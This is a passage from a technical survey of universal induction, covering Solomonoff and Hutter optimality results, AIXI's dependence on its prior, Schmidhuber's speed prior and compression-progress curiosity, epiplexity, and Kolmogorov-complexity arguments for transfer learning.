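This theorem's benchmark is a predictor that knows the source, so the guarantee holds against every predictor, computable or not. It applies only if the source is computable, and only on average over the sequences the source might produce.

### Pareto optimality and the best weights

Hutter also proved that M is Pareto optimal, meaning that no predictor does at least as well as M on every source in the mixture and better on at least one. Such a predictor would have a lower weighted average loss over the sources than M, but M by construction minimises that average.

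Pareto optimality is defined here against all predictors, but it is easy to satisfy. The proof needs only positive weights, so it also covers a learner that prefers complicated hypotheses. If we count errors and allow every computable sequence, *every* fixed rule for guessing the next bit is Pareto optimal. Any two different rules have a shortest history after which they disagree. The first rule makes fewer errors than the second on the sequence that begins with this history and then follows the first rule's predictions. Even a rule that expects every pattern to break is therefore Pareto optimal. Hutter calls Pareto optimality a minimal demand, which seems right.

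The choice of weights needs a separate argument. All the bounds get better as the weight of the true source increases, but the weights can add up to at most 1. Suppose someone proposes another prior v, which a program of K(v) bits can approximate from below. One can then describe any source ν by giving the program for v, followed by ν's codeword in the code that v defines. Hence

K(ν) ≤ K(v) − log₂ v(ν) + constant.

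If a prior v has a 50-bit program and gives the true source a weight of 2⁻³⁰, the universal weight 2^(−K) is at least 2⁻⁸⁰, up to the constant. The universal weight is therefore smaller than v's by a factor of at most about 2⁵⁰, whichever source is true. In this sense, the universal weights are optimal among priors that have short programs. Hutter concedes that this is "more of a bootstrap argument", since it assumes a preference for simple priors to justify a preference for simple sources.

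### Errors still to come

A bound on the total error includes the errors a learner made at the beginning, which may no longer matter. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, bound only what is still to come. After a history x of l symbols, M's regret on any continuation, compared with a predictor that knows μ, is at most

K(μ | x) + K(l) + constant,

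where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it has x as input. This is the result behind the earlier example of the repeated image.

Some term like K(l) is necessary, as shown by a source that writes l zeros and then ones for ever. After l zeros, the length of the history x is exactly the point at which the source changes, so a very short program can compute the source from x, and K(μ | x) is close to zero. But M gives a change at this point a probability of only about 2^(−K(l)), so it loses about K(l) bits.

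Chernov and colleagues also prove a bound without K(l). It uses a version of conditional complexity in which a program cannot exploit the point where the history ends, and it adds a term for how untypical the history is of μ. For typical histories, this bound does not grow with the history's length. Suppose a sequence repeats a block of n zeros and a one, and the learner has seen one block. The bound with K(l) is roughly K(n), which is at least 20 bits for most numbers around a million. The bound without it is roughly K(K(n)), the number of bits needed to describe a number like 20, which is much smaller.

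All of this assumes that the learner sees the actual outcome. If it learns only whether its guess of the repeated image was right, it may have to try every possible image, and the number of errors can rise from about K(μ) to about 2^(K(μ)).

### What an interpreter costs

The additive constants in these theorems depend on the reference machine and can be larger than everything else in the bound. Suppose the true source has a 100-bit program on machine V, but we measure program length on machine U, where an interpreter for V takes 1,000 bits. The invariance theorem then guarantees a 1,100-bit program on U, and every bound has to use that length unless a shorter program exists.

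A betting game that Hutter analyses illustrates the difference. A dealer throws one of two dice, one with four white faces and two black, the other with two white and four black. A fixed rule, such as one based on the digits of π, determines which die comes next. A bet on the colour costs $3 and returns $5 if it is right. On average, someone who bets at random loses 50 cents a round, and someone who knows the rule gains 33 cents. The universal learner's expected profit becomes positive after at most about 229 rounds per bit of K(μ).

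| | 100 bits | 1,100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on M's total squared error | 35 | 381 |
| Limit on log loss over 1,000 yes-or-no answers that follow a rule exactly | 100 | 1,100 |
| Cases needed to repay the bits, if the best predictor is right 68% of the time | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Rounds until the dice game is profitable | 22,900 | 252,000 |

Guessing at random loses 1,000 bits on the 1,000 answers, so it already meets the larger guarantee. The third row is for a predictor that is right 68% of the time, which saves about 0.1 bits per case compared with guessing. In a clinical trial with 300 patients, each of whom recovers or does not, even a rule that predicts every outcome saves only 300 bits compared with guessing, which is too few to offset 1,100 bits.

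On some reference machines, the learner's predictions are as bad as its weak guarantee suggests, though a weak guarantee does not always mean bad predictions. The following example adapts a construction from Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A machine reads the first 1,000 bits of its program as a mask, runs the rest of the program on U, and flips each of the first 1,000 output bits wherever the mask has a one. The machine is universal, since a mask of zeros leaves U's output unchanged. But when the program bits are coin flips, so is the mask, and so are the first 1,000 bits of output. A learner that uses this machine and has seen 999 ones still gives the next one a probability of one half. It predicts bit 1,001 as if it had not seen the first 1,000 bits, and starts learning only from there.

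Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to this learner too. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), remarks that the method succeeds in the limit even for terrible machines. This is little help in practice, because for any fixed amount of data there is a machine with a longer mask. As Ebtekar and colleagues put it, universal priors can distribute their probability in any way at all over the sequences of a given finite length. A theorem about the limit therefore does not favour any prediction over another at the point where somebody has to make one. Even in the limit the agreement is incomplete, since Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never come together. (These sequences are not computable, because on a computable one both predictors converge to the truth.)

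A natural reference machine would help, and Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one. Müller let universal machines simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and looked for a stable long-run share for each machine, but no stable distribution exists.

### Agents with bad priors

AIXI is Hutter's extension of the theory from predicting to acting. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments that could respond to its actions in this way. AIXI weights them by 2^(−K), updates the weights on what it sees, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward under the same initial weighting, so AIXI has the highest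 possible score by construction. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, but not necessarily those of actions it never tries.

A bad prior can permanently harm an agent. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The prior gives about 99% of its weight to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after any other action. The ordinary mixture gets the remaining 1%. The two make identical predictions while the agent does nothing, so its experience cannot change the probability it assigns to each. Any other action has an expected reward of at most 0.01, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects more than that from doing nothing.

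The dogmatic prior is still universal, and its machine is fairly close to an ordinary one. It can run ordinary programs with 7 extra bits. An ordinary machine can simulate it using an interpreter that contains little more than a description of the policy, the 1% threshold and the ordinary machine. If the policy is simple, requiring short interpreters in both directions would therefore not exclude this machine, although it would exclude the one with the 1,000-bit mask.

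Seven bits would hardly matter to a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it guesses, but an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each bit predicted correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. The problem disappears if AIXI maximises only the next reward, because a predicted loss of later rewards then has no effect on its choices.

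Two of the optimality claims for AIXI turn out to mean little. The first relies on an intelligence score that depends on the choice of reference machine. Whichever machine we use for scoring, AIXI with a suitably bad prior scores close to the minimum, and any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. The second claim, Pareto optimality, is trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, by much the same argument as for the guessing rules. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

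One kind of optimality can hold whichever reference machine is chosen. If the agent explores more than AIXI does, its average shortfall from the best achievable reward can tend to zero in every computable environment. However, such an agent must take exploratory actions that it expects will greatly reduce its reward. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, because the best achievable reward inside the trap is low.

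### From simple to accessible

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland proposed a different answer in September 2026. They ask what information the learner already has, and no longer look for a machine that is natural in itself. Their "information vantage point" is a fixed universal machine U together with a store of data q that programs can consult freely. For an AI system with a command line, q might hold its disks and a copy of the internet. M^q(x) is the probability that U, with access to q, outputs x when its program is generated by coin flips.

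Accessibility then depends on how short a pointer to something is, given q. Ebtekar and colleagues use the example of the text of *Hamlet*, which one can write out in full, compress, give a command to download, or call "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows where to find a copy. The text is equally complex in all four cases, but it is far more accessible in the last. A long, intricate program can thus have a high prior if it is already in the store. In the example with the 19 elements, it is easy to write a learner that settles on f₁(x) = x after the first observation. A learner that settles on f₂ that early would need built-in information equivalent to the observations still to come.

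The main result, their Theorem 3, compares M^q with any rival predictor μ_p, where p is the rival's code. It needs a measure of how much p reveals about the data x to someone who already has q:

MI^q(p : x) = log₂ ( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ).

This is the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of x. The theorem states that for every sequence x, whatever produced it,

loss of M^q − loss of μ_p ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) + c ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c′,

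where the losses are log losses and the constants c and c′ depend only on U.

The proof starts from the difference in loss, which is log₂(μ_p(x) / M^q(x)). If the store contains the rival's code p, a short fixed program can make U run that code and use the remaining coin flips as the rival's source of randomness. This imitates the rival exactly, so M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x). The difference in loss is therefore at most log₂(M^p(x) / M^q(x)) plus a constant. Multiplying and dividing by M^(p,q)(x) inside the logarithm splits this into the two information terms. The second term cannot be much below zero, because a program can always ignore extra data, and dropping it gives the simpler bound.

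Suppose x takes 1,000 bits to describe with q, 700 with p, and 400 with both. Then p adds 600 bits of information to q, and q adds 300 to p, so M^q loses at most about 300 bits more than the rival. The older kind of bound on this extra loss is the whole length of p, given q. That can be far too high, for example if the rival's code includes a long random string unrelated to the data. Such a string makes p long but adds nothing to MI^q(p : x).

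A rival can therefore beat M^q substantially only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks, for example because someone copied in the test answers. A further theorem shows that if a program of r bits, with access to q and to coin flips, writes the rival's code p, the expected value of MI^q(p : x) is at most r plus a constant. Ebtekar and colleagues extend this bound to human engineers by assuming that all physical processes are computable.

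So M^q is nearly optimal among the predictors that someone at the same vantage point could find. If the world is unpredictable from q, M^q will still do badly, and the theorem guarantees only that the accessible alternatives will not do much better. Ebtekar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because our knowledge limits which predictors we can build without limiting what the world can do.

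### Whether the vantage point settles the choice of machine

Mathematically, a machine with a finite store is another universal machine. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and say that M^q is then classical Solomonoff induction on that machine. They add a reason for choosing it. The choice matters in practice because it shrinks the constant. If the 1,000-bit interpreter for V is one of a million programs in the store, a pointer to it takes at most 39 bits in a simple code for numbers. The guarantee for the 100-bit source is then about 139 bits instead of 1,100, plus a constant that depends on U.

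That constant still depends on the choice of reference machine. On the machine with the 1,000-bit mask, it would be at least 1,000 bits, since the mask hides every pattern in the first thousand bits whatever the store contains. Ebtekar and colleagues advise choosing a U that makes the constants in their theorems small, which rules this machine out. Many machines remain, but the choice among them should make only a modest difference to prediction.

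The store's arrangement is also a choice, because its contents alone do not determine how long the pointers are. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible book of 410 pages. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that it would be useless as a store, because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book. It would be useful if someone had put *Hamlet* by the entrance, because the directions to it would then be short. Two learners with the same files in different arrangements therefore have different priors, although with a million files the difference is only tens of bits.

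A learner can also receive the same information either as the start of the sequence it is predicting or in the store. Suppose the information is a million zeros. If they start the sequence, M assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(1,000,000)) to the next symbol being a one. If they are in the store and a new sequence begins, the probability of a one stays above a fixed level, however many zeros the store contains. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first method keeps the total loss low over the zeros and the new data together, while the second limits the loss on the new data alone. Both aims are reasonable, so what a learner knows does not by itself determine what it should predict.

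The theorem also covers only log loss, not the number of errors. Putnam's procedure produces a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of them right. Hutter's older bounds cover errors, but only on average over sequences from a computable source, and no computable source produces this one. The reply is weaker for agents, because the dogmatic prior needs a constant of only a few bits.

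On balance, the vantage point turns most of an arbitrary choice into a question of fact about what the learner has access to, though a smaller choice remains. Sterkenburg had raised a more basic objection to optimality claims of this kind in March 2026. If only computable predictors count as possible rivals, the universal mixture is not itself a possible predictor. M^q is likewise not computable from its own vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as an ideal for unlimited computing power, and they describe an approximation that runs all programs side by side and gives each n-bit initial segment of a program a share 2^(−n) of the time. The approximation can compete with any predictor that is both short and fast, but the slowdown is exponential in the predictor's length and reaches a factor of about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit predictor.

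## Schmidhuber's speed prior and compression progress, 2000 to 2026

Solomonoff's prior weighs a program by its length alone, so a program that would need billions of years to write its next bit counts as much as one of the same length that writes it at once. Schmidhuber proposed a prior that also penalises running time, first in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and then in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He later used compression to guide what an agent chooses to learn from, rewarding the agent whenever it finds a shorter description of its past.

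### A penalty for running time

Coin flips define the speed prior S, as they define M, but they now also determine how long the machine may run:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, allow the machine 2^i steps.
2. Run the machine. Each time it reads a new input bit, choose the bit by a coin toss and halve the number of steps left.
3. Stop when the steps run out.

S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to write x needs an initial allowance of about 2^ℓ · t steps, because each of its bits halves the allowance. An allowance that large has a probability of about 2^(−ℓ)/t, and the coin produces the right ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that, up to a constant factor,

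S(x) = Σ 2^(−2 · length(p)) / time(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs p that write x. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight, and an extra bit of length divides it by four. Filan and colleagues also define a variant, S_Kt, in which an extra bit only halves the weight:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x).

Suppose two programs fit the same data but predict different next symbols. One is 20 bits long and finds each symbol by blind search, which has taken 2⁴⁰ steps so far (about a trillion). The other is 30 bits long because it contains a shortcut, and it has taken 2¹⁵ steps (32,768).

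| Prior | Short, slow program | Longer, fast program | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | the short one, by 1,024 to 1 |
| S | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁵ | the fast one, by 32 to 1 |
| S_Kt | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ | the fast one, by 32,768 to 1 |

As the data accumulate, the influence of slow programs shrinks towards zero. If a 20-bit program writes the first n symbols in n steps, its weight under S_Kt is 2⁻²⁰/n. All the rivals that need at least n³ steps have a combined weight of at most 1/n³, because by Kraft's inequality the numbers 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. The rivals' weight relative to the fast program's is therefore at most 2²⁰/n², which is about 1 after a thousand symbols and 1 in 10,000 after a hundred thousand. Schmidhuber had proved the corresponding theorem for S.

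None of this justifies giving fast programs the extra weight. Schmidhuber postulates that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) motivates this by assuming that a machine with limited resources computes everything we observe, without any true randomness. He infers that events which look random, such as neutron decay, follow a short and fast algorithm that nobody has found yet. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* concedes that there is no known limit on how long the search for this algorithm might take, so a failed search would not refute the idea. The claim that S suits our world depends on something like this physical assumption, though the theorems about S do not.

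### Error bounds and computing times

For fourteen years, the only known guarantee for S applied to data from a source much like S itself. Filan and colleagues then proved the first bounds for a class of sources defined independently of S. The class consists of sources whose probabilities a computer can calculate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length.

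The proof adapts Solomonoff's dominance argument. S_Kt gives a sequence of n symbols at least the true source's probability, divided by a polynomial in n that accounts for the running time. Taking logarithms turns this polynomial into a regret that grows like log n, where M's regret stays below a constant. If D is the regret and L_μ the loss of someone who knows the source, the predictor based on S_Kt loses at most

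2D + 2√(L_μ · D)

more. On a sequence without randomness L_μ is zero, so the number of errors grows at most like log n. The bound only doubles when the sequence grows from a thousand symbols to a million.

For Schmidhuber's original S, Filan and colleagues obtain the same result only for sequences without randomness. Their method fails on random sources because S divides a program's weight by four for every input bit, including bits that only reproduce the randomness in the data. For n flips of a fair coin, their bound on regret is about n bits, which guarantees nothing. They suspect that no good bound exists for random sources, but the question is open.

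The variant with the better guarantee takes longer to compute:

| | S | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an arbitrary string of n bits | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| Time along a sequence that some program writes in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
| Regret bound for random sources | none that is useful | grows like log n |

No program can compute either prior in polynomial time on every string. If one could, Putnam's procedure would turn it into a fast program that generates a sequence on which every prediction is wrong, but the error bounds rule out such a program.

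The speed prior is computable, unlike M, but nobody can use it directly. Even the "polynomial" entry in the table is far from practical, because the number of steps in that proof contains a factor of about 2^(2 · length(p)), where p is the program behind the sequence. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10⁶⁰.

### What counts as a pattern for a bounded learner

The speed prior accounts for the time a program takes to run, but finding the program can take far longer. An extreme example is a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose the seed has 256 bits, the string has a million, and the generator and seed together form a 2,000-bit program. Because this program is short and fast, the string is simple under both M and the speed prior. But a learner that doesn't know the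 seed might have to try 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and until it finds the right one, it can only guess the next bit.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information so that the string counts as random for such a learner. They apply the two-part code of MDL, but allow only models that can compute probabilities and produce samples within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

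length(P) + expected value of −log₂ P(X)

among these models, where X is the data. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The other term, evaluated at P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable. Assuming that pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture, Finzi and colleagues prove that their output has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for every polynomial-time learner. In the example, nearly all of the million bits count as noise.

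The same measure distinguishes patterns produced by equally short programs. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify the whole rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, so the models kept learning structure.

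One way to estimate that structure is to add up how far the loss at each training step lies above the final loss. If successive losses are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. This is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Finzi and colleagues also use a slower method that produces an actual code for the trained network, and the two methods usually rank datasets in the same order.

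A learner with little computing power may need a longer description than the process that made the data. In a further experiment with rule 54, one model had to predict the final state directly, while another could write out the intermediate states. With little computation, the direct model gave the shorter total description. Its epiplexity rose as training continued, probably because it learned a growing catalogue of moving shapes and their collisions. Above a threshold of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the description became much shorter, probably because the model had learned the eight-bit rule and applied it repeatedly.

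A chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues also complicates the idea that simpler is better for new tasks. They trained one model on games with the final position written after the moves, and another on games with the position written first. Putting the position first makes the data harder to predict and raises its epiplexity, since the model has to work out how the position arose. After further training on new tasks, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained on the harder order was clearly better at judging which side had the better position. The extra structure it had learned helped because that task needed it. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whatever its content, so high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

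### Reward for saved bits

Schmidhuber's compression progress is a rule for an agent that can choose what to observe, whereas the learners discussed so far take their data as given. He stated it in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) and more fully in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The agent stores everything it has observed and done. A compressor, such as a neural network that predicts the next observation, tries to shorten this history, while a separate controller chooses actions to maximise expected reward.

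Let h be the history up to time t + 1, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that compressor p needs for it, including the bits for p itself. The reward for replacing the old compressor by a new one is

r(t + 1) = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Suppose the agent can watch one of several lamps for 1,000 seconds and records each second whether the lamp is on or off. One lamp repeats a ten-second pattern. Once the compressor has found the pattern, it needs 10 bits to store it and perhaps 40 for the instruction to repeat it.

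| What the agent watches | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with an undiscovered pattern | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| The same lamp once the pattern is known | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Lamp that follows coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise would watch the random lamp forever because it never becomes predictable, while an agent rewarded for short descriptions would prefer a dark room. An agent rewarded for compression progress would do neither. It also gets no reward for memorising the coin flips, because that only moves 1,000 bits from the data into the compressor.

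Both compressors have to encode the same history. Otherwise every new observation would count as a loss because it lengthens the history. The rewards on a fixed history therefore add up to the total number of bits saved, so 1,000 bits first stored verbatim can never yield more than 1,000 bits of reward. To earn more, the agent has to find something new that it can learn. Schmidhuber also allows a version in which C includes the logarithm of the compressor's running time. Halving the time then lowers C by one bit, a trade-off close to that of the speed prior.

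Schmidhuber says he assumes that better compression of the past leads to better predictions in realistic worlds, and his formula does not prove it. The error bounds of statistical learning theory do not justify the assumption either, because they require i.i.d. data and this agent's actions influence what it sees. The proposal adds a way for the agent to look for data it can still learn from.

The number of bits saved can also overstate how much an agent has learned that is useful elsewhere. If an agent sees the million pseudorandom bits from the earlier example, and then the seed and the generator, its stored history shrinks by nearly a million bits. It gets an enormous reward but has learned to predict only that one string. Discovering a law of motion might save far fewer bits on the stored history but help in many new situations.

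### From prediction error to learning progress

The systems that Schmidhuber lists as implementations approximate the formula. None of the four described here repeatedly compressed its whole history to count the bits saved. One from 1990 rewarded prediction errors and could therefore get stuck on noise. Its 1991 successor trained another network to predict how much the predictor would change, and rewarded expected change. A 1995 version measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictor's probabilities before and after an observation. In 1997 Schmidhuber let two programs bet against each other on the results of small computations, so each gained by knowing a regularity that the other did not. He reports that such curiosity rewards can help an agent collect ordinary rewards sooner.

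Noise is still a problem for curious agents, known as the noisy-TV problem after an agent that cannot stop watching static. Hou, An and Du (2025) address it in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* by rewarding the agent when its prediction error falls. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates what the error would have been before the latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this estimate minus the logarithm of the actual error. If the error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. For static, the error stays the same, so the reward averages about zero. In tests with added noise, the agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze than agents with other curiosity rewards, and it scored higher in Atari games.

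This is good evidence that rewarding progress helps exploration. It is weaker evidence that compression itself helps, because the reward depends on errors on new observations, not on the size of the network or the length of the stored history. Hou and colleagues prove, for a simplified noise model, that the reward is at least a fixed positive multiple of the information gained about the network's weights, and is zero exactly when that gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but these results allow a larger reward to go with a smaller gain.

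Every such measure depends on the learner. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which a short program can compute but which look random to any simple statistical predictor. An agent with such a predictor would soon lose interest in π, while one that searches through programs might find the short program and greatly compress the digits. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, an agent can never be sure that a sequence it has failed to compress is noise. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) measures progress by changes in a network's weights rather than in its loss, and says that what counts as progress "is not settled".

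### Beauty, science and art

Schmidhuber applies the same idea to people. Observers find an object more beautiful the fewer bits they need to encode it, and they find it interesting while that number is falling. Listeners are bored by a song they have heard ten times in a row, because they have nothing left to learn from it, and by one in a wholly unfamiliar style, because they cannot find its regularities. Newton's law of gravity was a discovery because it shortened the description of many observations of falling objects, and general relativity shortened it further. Jokes are also supposed to please by revealing an unexpected way to shorten a description.

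These claims are a research programme, and Schmidhuber himself calls them postulates. He supports them mostly with qualitative examples, including a drawing of a face that he built from a simple grid after hundreds of failed attempts, and his own grin while he learned to juggle. He mentions one experimental result, from 2005, in which Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti found that the divergence measure from 1995 explained some patterns of human visual attention better than earlier accounts. He also proposes testing the claims directly by asking people how rewarding a task feels and checking whether it feels most rewarding when their predictions improve fastest. Even a positive result would support the account of curiosity more than the account of beauty. A favourite song can remain beautiful for decades, which fits the theory, but so can a complicated song that the listener has never learned to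 encode briefly.

### Predicting progress before paying for it

Measuring compression progress exactly takes a lot of computation. If an agent compares two compressors on its whole history after every observation, the compressors will have processed about 10¹² observations, counting repeats, by the millionth. Schmidhuber's scheme allows comparisons to run separately and less often, but then the reward arrives long after the action that produced it, and the controller must identify that action. In 2008, he listed measuring progress with less computation as an open problem.

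A deeper difficulty is that the agent knows the reward only after it has done the learning. Vincent Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They imagine a learner that tries models of increasing complexity on a fixed string and records the shortest total description so far. They show that if the last improvement came at a model complexity of m bits and the learner has now reached t bits, the probability of any further improvement is roughly 2^(−(t − m)). This probability depends on how recent the last improvement was and hardly at all on its size. After ten bits without improvement, it would be about one in a thousand.

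The estimate is imprecise because its exponent has an error term proportional to the logarithm of the string's length, and that logarithm is about 20 for a million-bit history. The formula is therefore informative only after a long stagnation. The theory also translates model complexity into computing time using the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number of steps that a halting program of a given length can take and grows faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that experiments with three simple universal computing systems show the same trends at practical running times.

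How much progress to expect also depends on the prior. Suppose the best description so far has 200 bits and the learner has tried models of up to 100 bits. If a further improvement exists, the expected saving is about 2 bits under a prior based only on the length of the raw string, and about 50 under Solomonoff's prior. Under the speed prior, expected progress is close to zero, because this prior assigns very low probability to a string with a much shorter but extremely slow description. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute part of this result to the enormous running times in the theory and expect a milder effect in practice.

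## Compressed latent representations and transfer between tasks, 1999 to 2026

Simpler latent representations may help a learner generalise to new cases of the task it trained on, or to a new task. The second is called transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to learn another from less data. In both situations, an encoder turns the input into a code and a decoder turns the code into an answer. The arguments below differ in whether they depend on the encoder, the decoder or the code being simple.

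### What a shared part saves

The formal case for transfer uses the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(h₂ | h₁), the length of the shortest program that produces the second task's hypothesis, h₂, when given the first task's, h₁. If the two tasks share structure, K(h₂ | h₁) is much smaller than K(h₂), so a learner that already has h₁ needs data only to learn how h₂ differs from h₁.

Suppose that two diagnoses depend on the same kind of scan. The part that locates the organs takes 800 bits to describe, and each diagnosis adds 50 bits of its own. A learner that starts the second task from nothing needs an 850-bit hypothesis. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the description-length bound limits its generalisation gap to

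√( (850 · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.54.

A learner that takes over the shared part has to specify only 50 bits, and its limit is

√( (50 · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.14.

Without the shared part, it would need about 15,700 examples for the same guarantee. The saving grows with the number of tasks. Ten such diagnoses take 1,300 bits if the shared part is encoded once, compared with 8,500 if it is repeated for each diagnosis.

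The calculation assumes that the second task's examples are i.i.d., that the learner fixed the shared part before seeing them, and that the first task taught the learner that part. The last assumption fails if a network learned the first diagnosis from a mark that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. K(h₂ | h₁) would then be close to 850 bits, and the first task would be no help. Even when h₁ contains the shared part, the learner has to find it there, and a 20-bit pointer to it raises the limit from 0.14 to 0.16.

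The guarantee for the new task requires only that its decoder be short, given the encoder. A short code or a simple encoder does not improve the guarantee. The 800 bits for the shared part do not appear in the second bound, so the guarantee would be the same if that part took eight million bits.

Mahmud and Ray generalise the argument in *Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity*. Their ideal learner gives each hypothesis h the prior weight 2^(−K(h | t)), where t stands for the solutions of all earlier tasks. By Solomonoff's convergence theorem, the learner's total expected squared error is at most K(h | t) · ln 2 when h is true. No other computable way of using the earlier tasks improves this bound by more than a constant. Because a program can ignore its input, K(h | t) exceeds K(h) by at most a constant. Mahmud and Ray conclude that transfer is always justified, even from unrelated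 tasks, although most researchers expected unrelated tasks to do harm. Their conclusion requires a learner that can ignore earlier tasks with almost no increase in its error bound, which is not guaranteed for a network that starts from another task's weights.

They tested a computable version with decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions about it. The prior penalised a new tree for each node that it did not share with an earlier tree, counting from the root. The learner saw 20% of the new dataset and had trees from one other dataset:

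| New task | Error without transfer | Error with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in *E. coli* | 20.6% | 9.7–11.3% |
| Australian credit applications | 23.2% | 15.2–15.5% |
| Mushrooms | 13.8% | 3.9–4.6% |
| Breast cancer | 10.3% | 7.8–8.3% |

The error fell in all 12 combinations. However, the most helpful source for classifying mushrooms was a set of German credit records, and it is hard to see what rules the two share. The prior does not penalise nodes reused from earlier trees, so part of the gain may come simply from allowing the learner larger trees.

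### How few bits a new task takes

Large language models provide a more recent test, because they learn from vast amounts of general text before anyone adapts them to a task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information the adaptation adds. They define the complexity of a task, given a model's weights θ, as

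C(task at score s | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least s with access to θ.

As with Kolmogorov complexity, one can only find upper bounds, and any program that reaches the score provides one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs from compressed prompts, compressed examples that the program uses to train the model further, and small sets of weight changes. Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium lengths, and weight changes for the longest.

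On a set of school mathematics problems, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. For a program of this length chosen to fit 10,000 problems that the model had never seen, the description-length bound would limit the generalisation gap to 0.39. The same bound would be vacuous if applied to all 32 billion weights.

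The information in the trained weights matters here as well as the network's design. For one smaller model, the best score researchers could reach was 67.6% with the trained weights and 1.1% with random ones. Reaching the higher score took a program of about five million bits. After the model was trained further on instructions and exercises, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. This drop in length is partly because the further training included examples of the same kind of problem.

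These lengths leave out the standard software libraries, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat as part of the reference machine. Nobody can estimate how long the programs would have to be without any model, so the total saving is unknown. The results fit the transfer argument well, since an enormous shared part is followed by a very short part for each task, but they are not evidence that the models' internal codes are simple.

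The saving can also depend on the direction of transfer. If a model can name dog and cat breeds, a short list of which breeds are dogs turns it into a model that tells dogs from cats. The reverse requires learning all the breeds. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) defines an asymmetric distance between tasks, and in its experiments this distance correlated with how easily a trained network could adapt to a new task.

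### The information bottleneck

A separate line of work simplifies the code itself. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code T for an input X that preserves as much information as possible about a target Y. They measured both quantities by mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing another. As *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013) writes it, the method chooses the encoder that minimises

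I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y).

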